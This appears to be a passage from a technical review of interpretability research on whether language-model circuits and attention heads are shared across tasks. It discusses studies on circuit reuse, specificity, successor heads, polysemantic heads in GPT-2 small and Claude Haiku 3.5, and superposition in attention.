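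The most varied examples of reuse involve features. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude Haiku 3.5 adds two-digit numbers. One feature is active when the model adds a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9, and it promotes answers ending in 5. The researchers also found this feature active in other text, including a table of astronomical measurements. Earlier periods in the table had lasted 38 or 39 minutes, and the model predicted that a period beginning at minute 6 would end at minute 45.

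Another example was a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so volume 36 appeared in 1995 (1959 + 36). When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for adding 9 and 9, the model predicted 1998. A name based only on how the feature behaves on written sums would therefore be too narrow.

In the same study, the features for adding 4 and 5 contribute in two ways. They normally push the model towards the answer "9". In "(4 + 5) * 3", where the answer is 27, they also feed later steps that multiply the 9 by 3. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that other features, which respond to the type of expression, determine which effect prevails. These examples are selected successes. The method gave the researchers satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, so the examples show that such reuse happens but not how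 common it is.

### The optimistic reading and later tests

Merullo and colleagues cautiously suggest that a fairly small number of general components may explain much of what language models do. If so, knowledge about components would accumulate, because a researcher who understood mover heads and inhibition heads from one task could study a new task by checking which known components the model uses for it and how they connect. They had some support for this, having used an analysis of GPT-2 small to correctly predict how to repair GPT-2 Medium's performance on a different task.

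That evidence came from two small models and a few artificial tasks, and later studies have only partly supported the conclusion. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) cites a 2024 test by Nainani and colleagues, who varied the IOI prompts and found that the model reused the circuit with extra input connections. The paper itself argues that researchers should assume neither reuse nor its absence in a new setting.

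The optimistic reading has held up fairly well for arithmetic, where models seem to reuse some of the same components across formats. *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* (2026) compares 13 models on sums written in digits and in words. Median accuracy was 87.4% for digits and 36.4% for English words. Models whose circuits for digits and English words overlapped more were more accurate in English (a correlation of 0.75). The relationship was weaker in Spanish and not statistically significant in Italian. With only 13 models, it may also be that better models have both higher accuracy and more overlap. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) reports a compact core of neurons that serves symbolic sums, computer code and word problems, while less important neurons are more specific to one format.

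Translation provides similar evidence. In *Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation*, Maka, Semerci and colleagues (2026) forced attention heads in four models to attend to particular words, such as the noun that a pronoun refers to. Forcing some heads in this way improved the translation for several relations between words. How strongly a head normally attended to a relation was a poor guide to whether more attention would help, which is a problem for any label based on attention patterns alone.

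A head can also recur in two tasks and write something different in each. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, studied heads whose output, when translated into words, describes the task. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an average of 73% of these heads were the same whether the prompt gave an instruction or a few examples. But one of them wrote "cities" when the task was to name a capital and "companies" when it was to name a product's maker. Transplanting the heads' average outputs from a related task affected accuracy much less than transplanting outputs from the right task. One could still describe this as a single operation, writing the category of the expected answer, but we could not tell what a head writes in each task just by counting shared heads.

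The number of shared heads also doesn't explain why two tasks share them. The tasks may use the same method, or the heads may be ones that almost every task needs. Li and Subramani (2026) tested the second possibility in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* by removing one task's circuit and measuring the damage to other tasks.

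## Whether shared components mean a shared algorithm

Components that nearly every task needs reveal little about any one task. To measure how much of a circuit consists of such components, Li and Subramani compared circuits in five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters: two versions each of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, and Qwen3-4B. Their six tasks were two-digit addition, Boolean logic, IOI, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects in a short passage, and the easy and hard parts of ARC, a collection of science exam questions.

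### Consistency and specificity

Researchers usually judge a circuit by whether the model needs it for the task and whether it can produce the behaviour on its own. Li and Subramani argue that a circuit should also be consistent, meaning that mostly the same components matter across examples of the task, and specific, meaning that removing it harms its own task more than removing another task's circuit would.

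For each of 1,000 examples per task, the researchers scored every part of the model for its importance to the answer and kept the top 10% as that example's circuit. The task's circuit was made up of the parts that appeared in at least half of the example circuits. They did this once with whole components (234 to 1,188 attention heads and MLP blocks per model) and once with single MLP neurons (229,376 to 350,208 per model).

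Patching each part separately would have taken too long, so they used two faster approximations. EAP-IG, from *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, takes the difference in a part's activation between two prompts and multiplies it by the gradient, which measures how sensitive the answer is to that activation. The gradient at a single point can be zero even when swapping the activation would change the answer, so EAP-IG averages the gradient over several blends of the two prompts. Relevance patching (RelP) multiplies the same difference by a modified gradient.

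Three measures summarise the results. Let *Cᵢ* be the circuit for example *i*, and *S* the set of parts that appear in at least a share *P* of the examples' circuits. Then

Reuse@P = average over *i* of |*S* ∩ *Cᵢ*| / |*Cᵢ*|

If an example's circuit has 20 parts and 18 of them are in *S*, the example contributes 90%. The figures below use a *P* of 50% unless otherwise noted.

The Jaccard overlap of two circuits *A* and *B* is |*A* ∩ *B*| / |*A* ∪ *B*|, which is 1 for identical circuits and 0 for circuits that share no components. The 78% overlap in GPT-2 Medium is a Jaccard overlap.

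The specificity gap compares the damage from different removals. Write Δ(*A*, *B*) for the drop in accuracy on task *A* when researchers remove the circuit of task *B*. Then

specificity gap of *A* = Δ(*A*, *A*) − average of Δ(*A*, *B*) over the other tasks *B*

Suppose removing the addition circuit lowers accuracy on sums by 60 points, and removing the circuits for two other tasks lowers it by 50 and 58 points, an average of 54. The gap is 6 points, so the addition circuit matters little more for addition than the other two do. If the other two drops had been 10 and 20 points, the gap would have been 45 points.

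### Whole components recur and neurons are specific

| Parts of the circuit | Scoring method | Median Reuse@P | Average specificity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
| Heads and MLP blocks | RelP | 78.4% | 5.4 points |
| Neurons | EAP-IG | 3.9% | 29.4 points |
| Neurons | RelP | 4.5% | 26.8 points |

Circuits of whole components were consistent but barely specific, while neuron circuits were specific but inconsistent. The pattern was the same whether the researchers removed circuits by zero ablation or mean ablation. Overlap explains much of the difference in specificity. Under EAP-IG, the whole-component circuits of two different tasks overlapped by 0.56 on average, while neuron circuits shared almost nothing, except those for the two parts of ARC.

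Some parts belonged to only one of two tasks' whole-component circuits. The researchers removed these separately, this time counting only parts that appeared in every example's circuit. Removing them generally harmed other tasks at least as much as their own. The exception was addition, where removing the parts exclusive to its circuit reduced accuracy by 95% on sums and by 25% on the other tasks.

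Among the neuron circuits, IOI was the exception, since removing its own circuit left accuracy unchanged. A further experiment on Gemma-2-2B, using circuits built from sparse autoencoder features, suggests why. Removing the 256 features that recurred across IOI examples did no damage, but removing each example's own top features made the correct name far less probable. The researchers conclude that the recurring features encode the sentence template, while the features that select the name vary between examples. A circuit that includes only recurring components can therefore miss the ones that determine the answer.

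In other respects, features behaved much like neurons. Their average gap was 28.3% of the model's normal accuracy, compared with 29.7% for neurons. Their average reuse was 17.3%, compared with 9.4% for neurons, and most of that difference came from Addition. Switching from neurons to features therefore did not produce circuits that were both consistent and specific.

Whole components and neurons give different results partly because removing a circuit of whole components disables more of the model. Gemma-2-2B has 26 MLP blocks, and a circuit with the top 10% of its components contains about 24 of them. More than 90% of the components EAP-IG chose were MLP blocks, so any two circuits had to be nearly the same, and removing either one disabled most of the blocks. The neuron circuits in this model contained less than 1% of its neurons. Keeping 30% of the neurons per example instead of 10% reduced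 the average gap across models from 29.4 to 18.1 points. Still, the gaps for whole components were also close to zero in the Llama and Qwen models, where attention heads usually made up at least half of each circuit.

The RelP result is weaker evidence than it looks. Removing a whole-component circuit found by RelP reduced accuracy by only 11% of its normal level more than removing a random set of the same size and kind did. For EAP-IG, the difference was 56%. Components that matter little more than random ones for their own task can hardly be specific to it. The gap of 5.4 points is also an average across models, and it was about 13 points in both Gemma models and close to zero in the other three.

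The two methods also produced different whole-component circuits for the same task. The overlap was only 0.23, less than half the overlap between two different tasks under EAP-IG. The choice of method can therefore change which components are in a circuit more than the choice of task does, so comparing percentages from different studies is risky.

### The 17 components that all six tasks used

In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components appeared in all six circuits that EAP-IG found. Fourteen were MLP blocks, half of all the blocks in the model, and three were attention heads. Li and Subramani examined where the heads attended from the last position, using 16 prompts per task:

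- Head 4.10 sent 76% of its attention to the marker at the beginning of the text and 10% to the body of the prompt, so it behaved as an attention sink.
- Head 15.18 sent 74% to the body of the prompt. In three of the tasks, much of this went to the words that carry the problem: 34% to the digits in sums, and 47% each to the names in IOI and the truth values in Boolean logic.
- Head 9.21 divided its attention between the opening marker and the body. In multiple-choice questions, it favoured the answer labels more than about 90% of heads did.

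The researchers take this as preliminary evidence that the shared components are general-purpose. That interpretation fits the attention sink well but is less clearly right for head 15.18, which might follow one rule in all the tasks or separate rules for digits and names.

The researchers did not analyse the 14 MLP blocks, which are harder to interpret. They suggest that the blocks store knowledge, turn tokens into useful representations and adjust information about position, all of which any task would need. Each block has 8,192 neurons, so two tasks can share a block while using different neurons or features inside it. The neuron circuits overlap little, which suggests that this is common.

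### What each explanation predicts

Li and Subramani also consider the more favourable explanation that reuse may be how models generalise. Training may favour operations such as retrieving an item from the text because they work in contexts that were not in the training data. If so, shared components would deserve study in their own right.

Removing shared components can't show whether two tasks use the same algorithm. Removing a head that copies in the same way everywhere would harm many tasks because many algorithms reuse it, but removing an attention sink might harm many tasks too. Other experiments could distinguish the two explanations. If the shared components perform the same step in two tasks, a result the model computed in one task should be usable in the other, with a predictable effect on the answer. Models that share more components between two versions of a task should also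 do better on the less familiar version. Neither result should follow if the components only supply something that every task needs.

*Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* supports the second prediction for individual problems as well as for whole models. When a model correctly solved a sum written in words, it had usually relied more on the neurons it uses for digits than when it got one wrong. When it hardly used those neurons, its answer was almost always wrong, but it could still fail when it did use them. According to the paper, these measurements do not show which algorithm the neurons carry out.

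Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, tested the first prediction. They asked Llama-3.1-8B questions such as "what month is six months after August?" and found that the model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 into February. It uses the same 28 neurons in one MLP block for months, weekdays, hours and ordinary sums. Zeroing these neurons cut accuracy on sums from 95% to 24%, while zeroing all the others in that block cut it only to 86%.

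The more persuasive experiments moved information between tasks. Feucht and colleagues patched part of the activation from "6 + 8 =" into an unrelated question about months, and the model tended to answer "February". When they patched from the month question into an unrelated sum, it tended to answer 14. Sums of 3 and 15 both lead to March, but patching them into ordinary sums produced different numbers, so the patch carried the sum rather than the month. A component that every task needs for some unrelated reason would not produce these particular answers. However, the evidence covers only addition in a single model.

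A circuit can also be necessary for an unrelated task without being enough to perform it. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, built circuits from the connections between components and tested whether one task's circuit could perform another task with the rest of the model disabled. On their scale, 1 matches the full model and 0 matches a model with every connection disabled. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the circuit for addition scored 0.92 on addition but −0.17 on a task about which object is in which box. This result is compatible with the near-zero specificity gaps, since two tasks may need many of the same components but different connections between them.

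*Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) warns that a high score on this kind of test can mislead, because a circuit may do well on another task partly by leaving out components that normally oppose the right answer. The warning does not apply to low scores like the one for addition.

Rai and colleagues also suggest why the parts that matter might vary within a task. They wrote several versions of the same task, for example with two or three people in an IOI sentence, and tested 136 pairs of versions. Each version's circuit worked on the other version in only 43 pairs. A task defined by researchers may therefore involve several mechanisms, and the average over its examples may describe none of them well.

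### Different components can perform the same computation

Low overlap between circuits also doesn't reliably show that they use different algorithms. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) studied a copying task in which a model sees a sequence such as A B C D and later has to continue A B C with D. They varied only how common the tokens were, and extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models. The circuits for rare and common tokens looked different, but connections found for only one group of tokens also helped with the others. In all but the smallest model, the connections that most groups shared recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

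Repeating the search on the same kind of tokens also gave different circuits. Makou and colleagues think a model often has several equivalent routes to an answer, and the search keeps one more or less arbitrarily. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, they trained small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and answer from memory after another. In these models, the tests did find two mechanisms. The low overlap between EAP-IG and RelP may therefore be less worrying if the two methods select different parts of the same mechanism.

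Desai and Pendharkar (2026), in *Artificial Unintelligence?*, report a related result for tasks such as counting forwards or backwards through weekdays, months or musical notes. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the neuron circuits for seven such tasks had a median overlap of only 0.122. The researchers zeroed the neurons in one task's circuit while the model performed another, which reduced the margin between the right answer and the best wrong one. They then filled those neurons with activations from the first task. This restored much more of the lost margin when both tasks involved the same step, such as two places forward, than when the steps differed. The difference was 0.65 of the lost margin.

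The low overlap may partly reflect an incomplete search. The researchers counted only cases in which zeroing the first task's neurons affected the second task, so the second task also relied on some neurons that the search had left out of its circuit. The low overlap therefore does not show that two separate sets of neurons were computing the same thing.

*Weight Patching* (2026) describes a common sequence of stages across six instruction-following tasks, but the tasks had only limited overlap in their most important heads and neurons. Tasks can therefore share an algorithm whether they have many components in common or few, so researchers have to test for a shared algorithm separately from component overlap.

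### How much of the criticism applies to GPT-2 Medium

Li and Subramani say that Merullo and colleagues, among others, treated shared components as a sign of a shared algorithm without checking whether every task needs those components. This is a fair objection to the 78% figure on its own. But Merullo and colleagues patched only attention heads, so their figure could not be inflated by MLP blocks, which make up most of the shared parts in Llama-3.2-3B. They also found much less overlap with the circuits for completing a year and naming a capital, which would be surprising if their method mainly picked out heads that every task needs.

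Other evidence concerned the roles of individual heads. On repeated random tokens, the heads most important for detecting the repeated name or object behaved as duplicate token or induction heads. The mover heads copied in both tasks, and in the repair experiment they reacted to the inhibition heads as expected from the IOI circuit. If the mover heads were merely necessary for most tasks, there would be no particular reason to expect this reaction.

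This evidence does not cover all 25 shared heads equally. The repair experiment tested the connection from the inhibition heads to the mover heads, and the inhibition heads are not among the 25. The case for a shared algorithm is strong for the heads that copy the answer, reasonable for those that detect the repetition, and weaker for the minor heads that also count towards the 78%. Merullo and colleagues also did not test the model on an unrelated task with the shared heads removed.

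The criticism applies more fully to the finding of Lan and colleagues that Llama-2-7B fails at arithmetic when the heads it uses to continue series are removed. They compared this damage only with the damage from removing random heads. Removing the circuit for an unrelated task would be a better comparison.

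## Attention heads that do several unrelated things

A head that takes part in many tasks may perform the same operation in all of them, as the mover heads in GPT-2 Medium seem to, or it may be polysemantic and do something different in each. Researchers have to examine individual heads on many kinds of text to find out which. Detailed accounts exist for only a few heads, in models ranging from a four-layer toy to Claude Haiku 3.5.

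### Two jobs in the same prompt

One of the earliest examples comes from *A circuit for Python docstrings in a 4-layer attention-only transformer*, which traces how a small transformer with four layers of attention heads and no MLP blocks predicts argument names in Python code. Many Python functions begin with a docstring, a description that can list the function's arguments one per line, each after the marker ":param". If a function takes the arguments "load", "size", "files" and "last", and the docstring has already covered "load" and "size", the next name should be "files". The model predicted the correct name in about 75% of cases.

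The model could predict the next argument to document partly by counting lines, so the researchers added extra arguments to the function to make counting fail. The model still gave the right answer 56% of the time. It found the last documented argument, here "size", in the function's definition and predicted the argument after it.

Head 1.4 helps the model predict the next argument name, "files", in two ways. In the function definition, at the comma after "size", it attends to "size", as a previous token head would. At the end of the prompt, it attends from the last "param" to "size" in the docstring, because "size" followed the previous "param", as an induction head would. Replacing the head's output at either position with its output from prompts with other argument names hurt the model's prediction of the right answer. Later heads combine the two signals to find "files".

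Two attention patterns in one prompt could still come from a single rule, so the researchers wrote short prompts on which a pure induction head and a pure previous token head would behave differently. Each prompt was a start marker followed by S A B C S, where S is the same token both times. From the second S, an induction head would attend to A, the token after the first S, while a previous token head would attend to C. When S was "param", head 1.4 showed the induction pattern. When S was a comma, the head attended mostly to the comma itself and the few tokens before it. When S was an ordinary word such as "lemon", the head attended only to the start marker, which the researchers interpret as doing nothing.

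Even the current token doesn't fully determine what the head does. If the token just before the final comma was an equals sign instead of a word, the head seemed to switch to induction. The researchers think this is useful for arguments with default values, which Python programmers write with an equals sign.

A follow-up study in 2023 examined the same head on 5,000 prompts from the model's training data. This gave about 5 million rows of attention weights, each containing the weights from one position to every position it can attend to. The researchers assigned a row to a behaviour if that behaviour accounted for at least 95% of the row's attention. Attention to the last few tokens was the most common behaviour, followed by inactivity and rows that fitted no category. Many unclassified rows followed a consistent pattern that the researchers had not defined in advance. For example, about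 87% of rows at new lines indented by three or seven spaces were unclassified, and in most of these the head seemed to attend to an earlier line with a deeper indentation.

To test whether the model needs these behaviours, the researchers wrote three sets of prompts that resembled code in the training data, each set meant to elicit one behaviour. At the position where the behaviour should matter, they forced the head to attend only to the start marker.

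| Behaviour | Prompts | Right token ranked first | Mean probability of the right token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction | 120 | 93%, down to 25% | 0.28, down to 0.09 |
| Attending to a deeper indentation | 50 | 100%, down to 4% | 0.55, down to 0.11 |
| Attending to previous tokens | 50 | 100%, down to 80% | 0.87, down to 0.40 |

Redirecting the head's attention at other positions in the same prompts made little difference. In the induction prompts, the probability of the right token fell by less than five percentage points. The large drops therefore come from what the head does at one position. The evidence is weakest for attention to previous tokens, because the model still got 80% of those prompts right, though with much less confidence.

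The three sets of prompts were designed to bring out the behaviours, so these results do not indicate how often the head matters in ordinary text. The 5 million rows come from ordinary text, but they record only where the head attends. The researchers also made little progress in explaining how the head's weights produce the different patterns. It seems unlikely that one undiscovered rule covers them all, because attending to the last few tokens depends on position and induction depends on which words have occurred before.

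The researchers suggest that training favors using one head for several purposes because it saves parameters. This effect should be especially strong in a model with four layers and no MLP blocks, so head 1.4 is weak evidence about how common such heads are in other models.

### The successor head of Pythia-1.4B

Gould and colleagues define successor heads by a test on the model's weights. They take a token such as "Monday", run it through the model's first MLP block, multiply the result by the head's OV matrix and convert the output to logits. The head passes for that token if "Tuesday" gets the highest logit among all items in the test series. The test measures what the head would write if it attended to "Monday", but it doesn't show when the head attends to such words or what it writes when it attends to something else.

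Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) repeated the test on an 18-layer model. The best head gave the highest logit to the correct successor for about 80% of the items, and the second-best for about 60%. The researchers then ran the model on whole sequences such as "1 2 3 4 5" and measured how much mean ablation of each head changed the logit of the correct next item. The three heads that scored highest in the weight-based test ranked first, third and fifth by this measure. A high score in that test therefore identifies heads that matter for sequences, although the researchers left open whether the heads are also used in ordinary prose, such as a sentence about "the next day, Tuesday".

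Gould and colleagues examined this for one head, 12.0 in Pythia-1.4B. They sampled text from the Pile, the large public dataset the model was trained on, and used ablation to measure how much the head reduced the model's loss on each prediction. They then used simple rules to sort the predictions the head improved into categories.

Succession accounted for 38.2% of the total reduction in loss. About a third came from three other categories: acronyms (predicting the letters that stand for a phrase), greater-than (predicting a number larger than an earlier one, as at the end of a range of years) and copying. The remaining 28.7% fitted no category. With other ablation methods, succession's share was between 27% and 33%. By any of these measures, the label "successor head" describes well under half of what the head does for the model on ordinary text.

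The four categories might not be four separate operations, though. A single OV matrix could easily account for both succession and greater-than. In Anthropic's replication, the best head gave "2" the highest score when attending to "1", but "3" and "4" also scored well, and it nearly always lowered the scores of items earlier in the same series. A head like that would help predict both the next number in a list and a later year at the end of a range. The replication used a different model, so it is unclear whether head 12.0 works the same way.

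Copying looks more separate from succession. The Anthropic researchers tabulated what each head writes for each item in a series, then used a statistical method to split the tables into a few recurring patterns. Succession and copying came out as separate patterns. Acronyms are even harder to reconcile with succession, since going from a word to its first letter has nothing to do with order in a series. Head 12.0 is therefore probably polysemantic, but with perhaps two or three operations instead of four. The count can't be precise while more than a quarter of the head's effect is unexplained.

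Ablation provides causal evidence that the head is important, but the division into categories is not based on causal evidence. It depends on rules that researchers wrote after looking at examples, and a rule such as "the predicted number is larger than an earlier one" describes the text rather than the computation inside the head.

### The line width head of Claude Haiku 3.5

The line width head in Claude Haiku 3.5 acquired its name in a study of how the model decides where to break lines. Luger and colleagues looked at the same head on a broad sample of text with HeadVis, their tool for browsing attention patterns, and found that it attends in three situations:

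- From a newline to the previous newline. This is the behaviour behind the name. With help from heads in the layer before, which count characters, the head computes the width of the line.
- From the second part of a year to the first. The model's tokenizer, which cuts text into tokens, splits each year from 1000 to 1999 in two, so 1776 becomes "1" and "776". The head attends from "776" to "1".
- From a later part of a long word to an earlier one, for example from "ability" to "interpret" in "interpretability".

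Almost all the examples Luger and colleagues looked at belonged to one of these three groups. But three behaviours that look different to a person may be a single behaviour within the head, since different tokens can produce similar activations. To check, they took the pairs of positions between which the head moved the most information and recorded the head's query, key and output for each pair. They plotted these vectors using principal component analysis, which finds the few directions along which a set of vectors varies most. The three behaviours formed separate clusters in the queries, the keys and the outputs. The same analysis of the answer selection head in the same model produced one continuous cloud.

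Luger and colleagues treat this analysis as a way to generate hypotheses. The directions with the most variation may not affect where the head attends, and two behaviours might differ only in directions that the plot leaves out. Separate clusters are also weak evidence of separate functions. A head that copied everything it attended to would produce one cluster of outputs for newlines and another for the digit "1", because it was copying different things.

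A single rule would roughly fit all three behaviours, which is to attend from the end of a unit back to its beginning, whether the unit is a line, a number or a word. If the head followed this rule, its key weights should treat the beginnings of different units as similar. They apparently don't, since the nearest features to the one for years were all about years. This is better evidence for separate operations than the clusters are, although Luger and colleagues report it only for years.

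In individual examples with years, the head's attention came from a match between a feature for the token "1" and a feature for the three digits that follow, which suggests that it should work for every year from 1000 to 1999. But when Luger and colleagues changed only the year in a fixed prompt, the head attended strongly for years from 1000 to 1986 and not for later ones. Neither the attention patterns nor the features had shown this cutoff, and its cause is unknown. The description "links the two parts of a year" fits the examples that most people would think to try but fails for later years such as 1990, so a description of one role of a polysemantic head can be wrong in the same way as a label for the whole head.

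Luger and colleagues did not measure how disabling one of the three behaviours affects the model's predictions, so their evidence comes from inspecting the head's attention and activations. They did experiment with changing the year in the input, but measured only attention. The head is also unusually simple. It is in an early layer, where attention patterns are easiest to read, and the researchers chose it because its behaviours separated so well. However, they found it without much searching and expect there are more like it.

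Inspection can also make a head look more varied than it is. Another head in the same model responds mainly to places and people. In 98% of 185 sentences that each listed five cities as belonging to one country, four correctly and one wrongly, it attended from the country to the foreign city more than to any other city. But in a text about a trip to Zambia, it attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to the word "a" in an unrelated phrase, which looked like an entirely different behaviour.

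An earlier head had copied information about Zambia from the name of a Zambian charity to the position of the "a". The later head was again linking a country to something from elsewhere. When the researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the later head's attention to the "a" fell from 0.87 to 0.08. Someone who sorted this head's behaviour by the words it attends to would have counted two roles, although both followed the same rule. Luger and colleagues do not claim that the rule covers everything the head does, since many of its examples with place names had no odd one out.

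### An estimate for all 144 heads of GPT-2 small

Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, tried to find out how common such heads are by examining every head in GPT-2 small. Each head in this model produces 64 numbers at every position before its output matrix turns them into a vector in the residual stream. For each of the 12 layers, the researchers joined the outputs of the layer's 12 heads into one vector of 768 numbers and trained a sparse autoencoder to split that vector into features.

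Because the 768 numbers come in 12 blocks, each feature's direction does too, and the length of a block indicates how much the corresponding head contributes to the feature. If *d*ᵢ is the direction of feature *i* and *d*ᵢ,ₖ is its block for head *k*, the share of head *k* is

*h*ᵢ,ₖ = ‖*d*ᵢ,ₖ‖ / Σⱼ ‖*d*ᵢ,ⱼ‖

where ‖ ‖ is the length of a vector and the sum includes all 12 heads. If every block is equally long, each head has a share of 1/12, or about 8%. If one block is eleven times as long as each of the others, its head has a share of 11/22, or 50%.

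For each head, the researchers took the ten features in which it had the largest share and read examples of text that activated them. They counted a head as possibly having a single role if all ten features were closely related. Only 14 of the 144 heads in GPT-2 small qualified, so they estimated that at least 90% of its heads have several unrelated roles.

Several of the 14 heads are familiar. All ten features of head 4.11 fit a previous token head, and all ten of head 6.9 fit an induction head. Head 8.1 copies prepositions. Head 9.9, one of the name movers in the IOI circuit, is also among the 14, and its copying features usually but not always involve names.

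To check that the features reflect something real, the researchers tested head 10.2 without using the autoencoders. The head's features suggested two roles. One is to repeat a digit from earlier in the text, such as the 8 in "Image 2/8" when the text reaches "Image 5/". The other is to continue web addresses that end in a string of random-looking characters, such as links to pictures on Twitter. The researchers wrote prompts for each task and removed the heads in layer 10 one at a time. On both tasks, removing head 10.2 increased the loss more than removing any other head in the layer.

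This is causal evidence that the head takes part in both tasks, but the evidence that it performs two different operations comes from the list of features. Two operations are quite plausible, since the head can copy the repeated digit from the text, but the random characters in a new link usually aren't there to copy. The comparison covered only the 12 heads of one layer, so heads in other layers may matter more for either task.

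The researchers experimented on one of the 130 heads, which they chose because its features already pointed to two roles. For the rest, the estimate of 90% depends on people reading lists of features. The evidence is stronger for head 1.4 and the successor head in Pythia, because researchers measured how several of their behaviours affect predictions. There is no such measurement for the line width head.

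The estimate could be too low because it uses only the top ten features for each head. A head's dominant role could account for all ten, with its other roles appearing further down the list. Kissane and colleagues therefore treat ten related features as only weak evidence that a head has a single role, though they regard unrelated features as good evidence that it has more than one. Their method also favours features that come mostly from one head, so it misses whatever a head does jointly with others.

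The estimate could also be too high. Ten features is a small sample, so people may miss what connects them, and an autoencoder sometimes learns misleading features. The researchers could interpret about 80% of randomly sampled features on average, but only 60% in layer 8. If the features attributed to each head are interpretable at a similar rate, a typical list of ten includes about two that they couldn't interpret, which makes it hard to classify even a single-purpose head as having one purpose.

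The count also depends on how broadly one defines a role. Eight more heads had only one or two features that didn't fit a single role. If the researchers had counted these as single-role heads too, the estimate would have been about 85%. All ten features of head 5.10 respond to the subject of the surrounding text and promote related words. The researchers classified it as having several roles because some of the subjects were unrelated, but acknowledged that one could see it as a general "context head".

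The autoencoders make this problem worse. Each feature represents one direction in the output, so they split an operation that can write in many directions into many features. Luger and colleagues point this out for succession and the copying in induction. Kissane and colleagues found hundreds of features of the form "this particular token comes next by induction". Anyone who knows about induction heads can see that these features belong together. But if a head performs a general operation that nobody has described yet, its features may well look unrelated.

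The safer conclusion is that for most heads in GPT-2 small, no simple label covers even the ten features most associated with them. The evidence doesn't show that nine out of ten heads have several clearly separate jobs, as the line width head does. But even the safer conclusion is a serious problem for role labels, whether the exact figure is 85% or 95%.

### Several roles without superposition

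People often explain polysemantic components by superposition, and for neurons this is right. Kadem and Zheng cite head 1.4 as a sign that superposition extends to attention, but Luger and colleagues point out that a head can have several unrelated roles without it, because a head can write in many directions and a neuron can write in only one. Kadem and Zheng also say that polysemanticity appears to increase with scale, although this was not measured in any of the cases above.

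A small example shows how. Take an imaginary head with two roles, one for brackets in source code and one for names in news reports, and suppose its OV matrix is

W_OV = *u*₁*v*₁ᵀ + *u*₂*v*₂ᵀ

The vectors *v*₁ and *v*₂ have length 1 and are orthogonal, which means that their dot product is zero. The same is true of *u*₁ and *u*₂. When the head attends to a position with the vector *x*, it writes

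W_OV *x* = (*v*₁ · *x*) *u*₁ + (*v*₂ · *x*) *u*₂

In other words, it measures how much of *v*₁ there is in *x* and writes that amount of *u*₁, then does the same with *v*₂ and *u*₂. In a residual stream with only four dimensions, let *v*₁ = (1, 0, 0, 0) stand for an opening bracket and *v*₂ = (0, 1, 0, 0) for a first name, and let *u*₁ = (0, 0, 1, 0) and *u*₂ = (0, 0, 0, 1). The matrix is then

```
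0 0 0 0
0 0 0 0
1 0 0 0
0 1 0 0
```

If the head attends to a bracket, with *x* = (3, 0, 0, 0), it writes (0, 0, 3, 0). If it attends to a first name, with *x* = (0, 2, 0, 0), it writes (0, 0, 0, 2). A later component that reads only the third number receives 3 in the first case and 0 in the second, while one that reads only the fourth receives 0 in the first and 2 in the second. Each component can use one of the head's roles and ignore the other, without information from any other head. Each feature has its own dimension in both the input and the output, so nothing is in superposition.

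A neuron cannot do this. Suppose a neuron computes the dot product of *x* with (1, 1.5, 0, 0) and writes the result in the direction *d*. The dot product is 3 for both the bracket and the first name, so the neuron adds 3*d* to the stream in either case, and no later component can use this output to distinguish them.

When a neuron responds to two unrelated features, other neurons have to resolve the ambiguity. For example, one neuron might respond to names and brackets, and a second to brackets and colour words. If both are active, there is a bracket. If only the first is active, there is a name, and if only the second is, there is a colour word. The two neurons represent three features in superposition, with the bracket feature spread over both.

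A head in GPT-2 small can have up to 64 terms like the two in the example. *Beyond Components* uses the singular value decomposition, which writes any matrix as a sum of such terms, with orthogonal vectors on both sides and a weight for each term. Counting the terms doesn't show how many roles a head has, because a head that copies whatever it attends to performs one operation but needs a separate term for every direction it can copy.

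The terms don't have to correspond to roles either. When two terms have equal weights, as in the example, the decomposition is not unique. The vectors *u*₁ + *u*₂ and *u*₁ − *u*₂, paired with *v*₁ + *v*₂ and *v*₁ − *v*₂ and scaled to length 1, give the same matrix. One of these new terms responds to brackets and names together, and the other responds to the difference between them, so someone looking at them might conclude that the head mixes the two. Identifying the roles also requires knowing what the head reads in actual text and which later components use the result.

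The attention half of a head is harder to divide among roles. A head has only one set of attention weights at each position, and they sum to one, so when more than one role applies, the roles compete for attention. Suppose a bracket scores 5 and a name scores 2. Attention weights are proportional to the exponential of the score, so if both are in the text and nothing else scores highly, the bracket gets about 95% of the attention. If there is no bracket, the name gets nearly all of it.

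As Luger and colleagues note, a head can follow a rule of the form "attend to A if there is one, and otherwise to B". Such a head could look as if it had two unrelated roles when it really has an order of priority. Luger and colleagues examined one pair of positions at a time, so they could not have seen this behavior, and they would like to know how often it occurs.

*When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?* (2026) suggests that trained models can use one attention head for several unrelated computations. Its experiments use transformers trained on artificial sequences in which several hidden processes evolve independently. The best prediction requires tracking each process separately, and the models represented the processes in orthogonal parts of the residual stream. Some heads specialised in one process, but others contributed to several, and some processes depended on several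 heads together. The arrangement depended on the sequences, the number of heads and how training went. Some heads made no sense individually, even though together they carried out exactly the computation that the theory required.

The last of these findings is a reminder that heads can be in superposition too, if a model spreads one operation over several heads that each do other things as well. Luger and colleagues suspect that this happens in real language models, but as of May 2026 they knew of no confirmed example. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) has since reported that when a method learns to split a model's attention weights into simpler parts, most of the query and key parts extend over all the heads in a layer. This is weak evidence that real models do have this kind of superposition.

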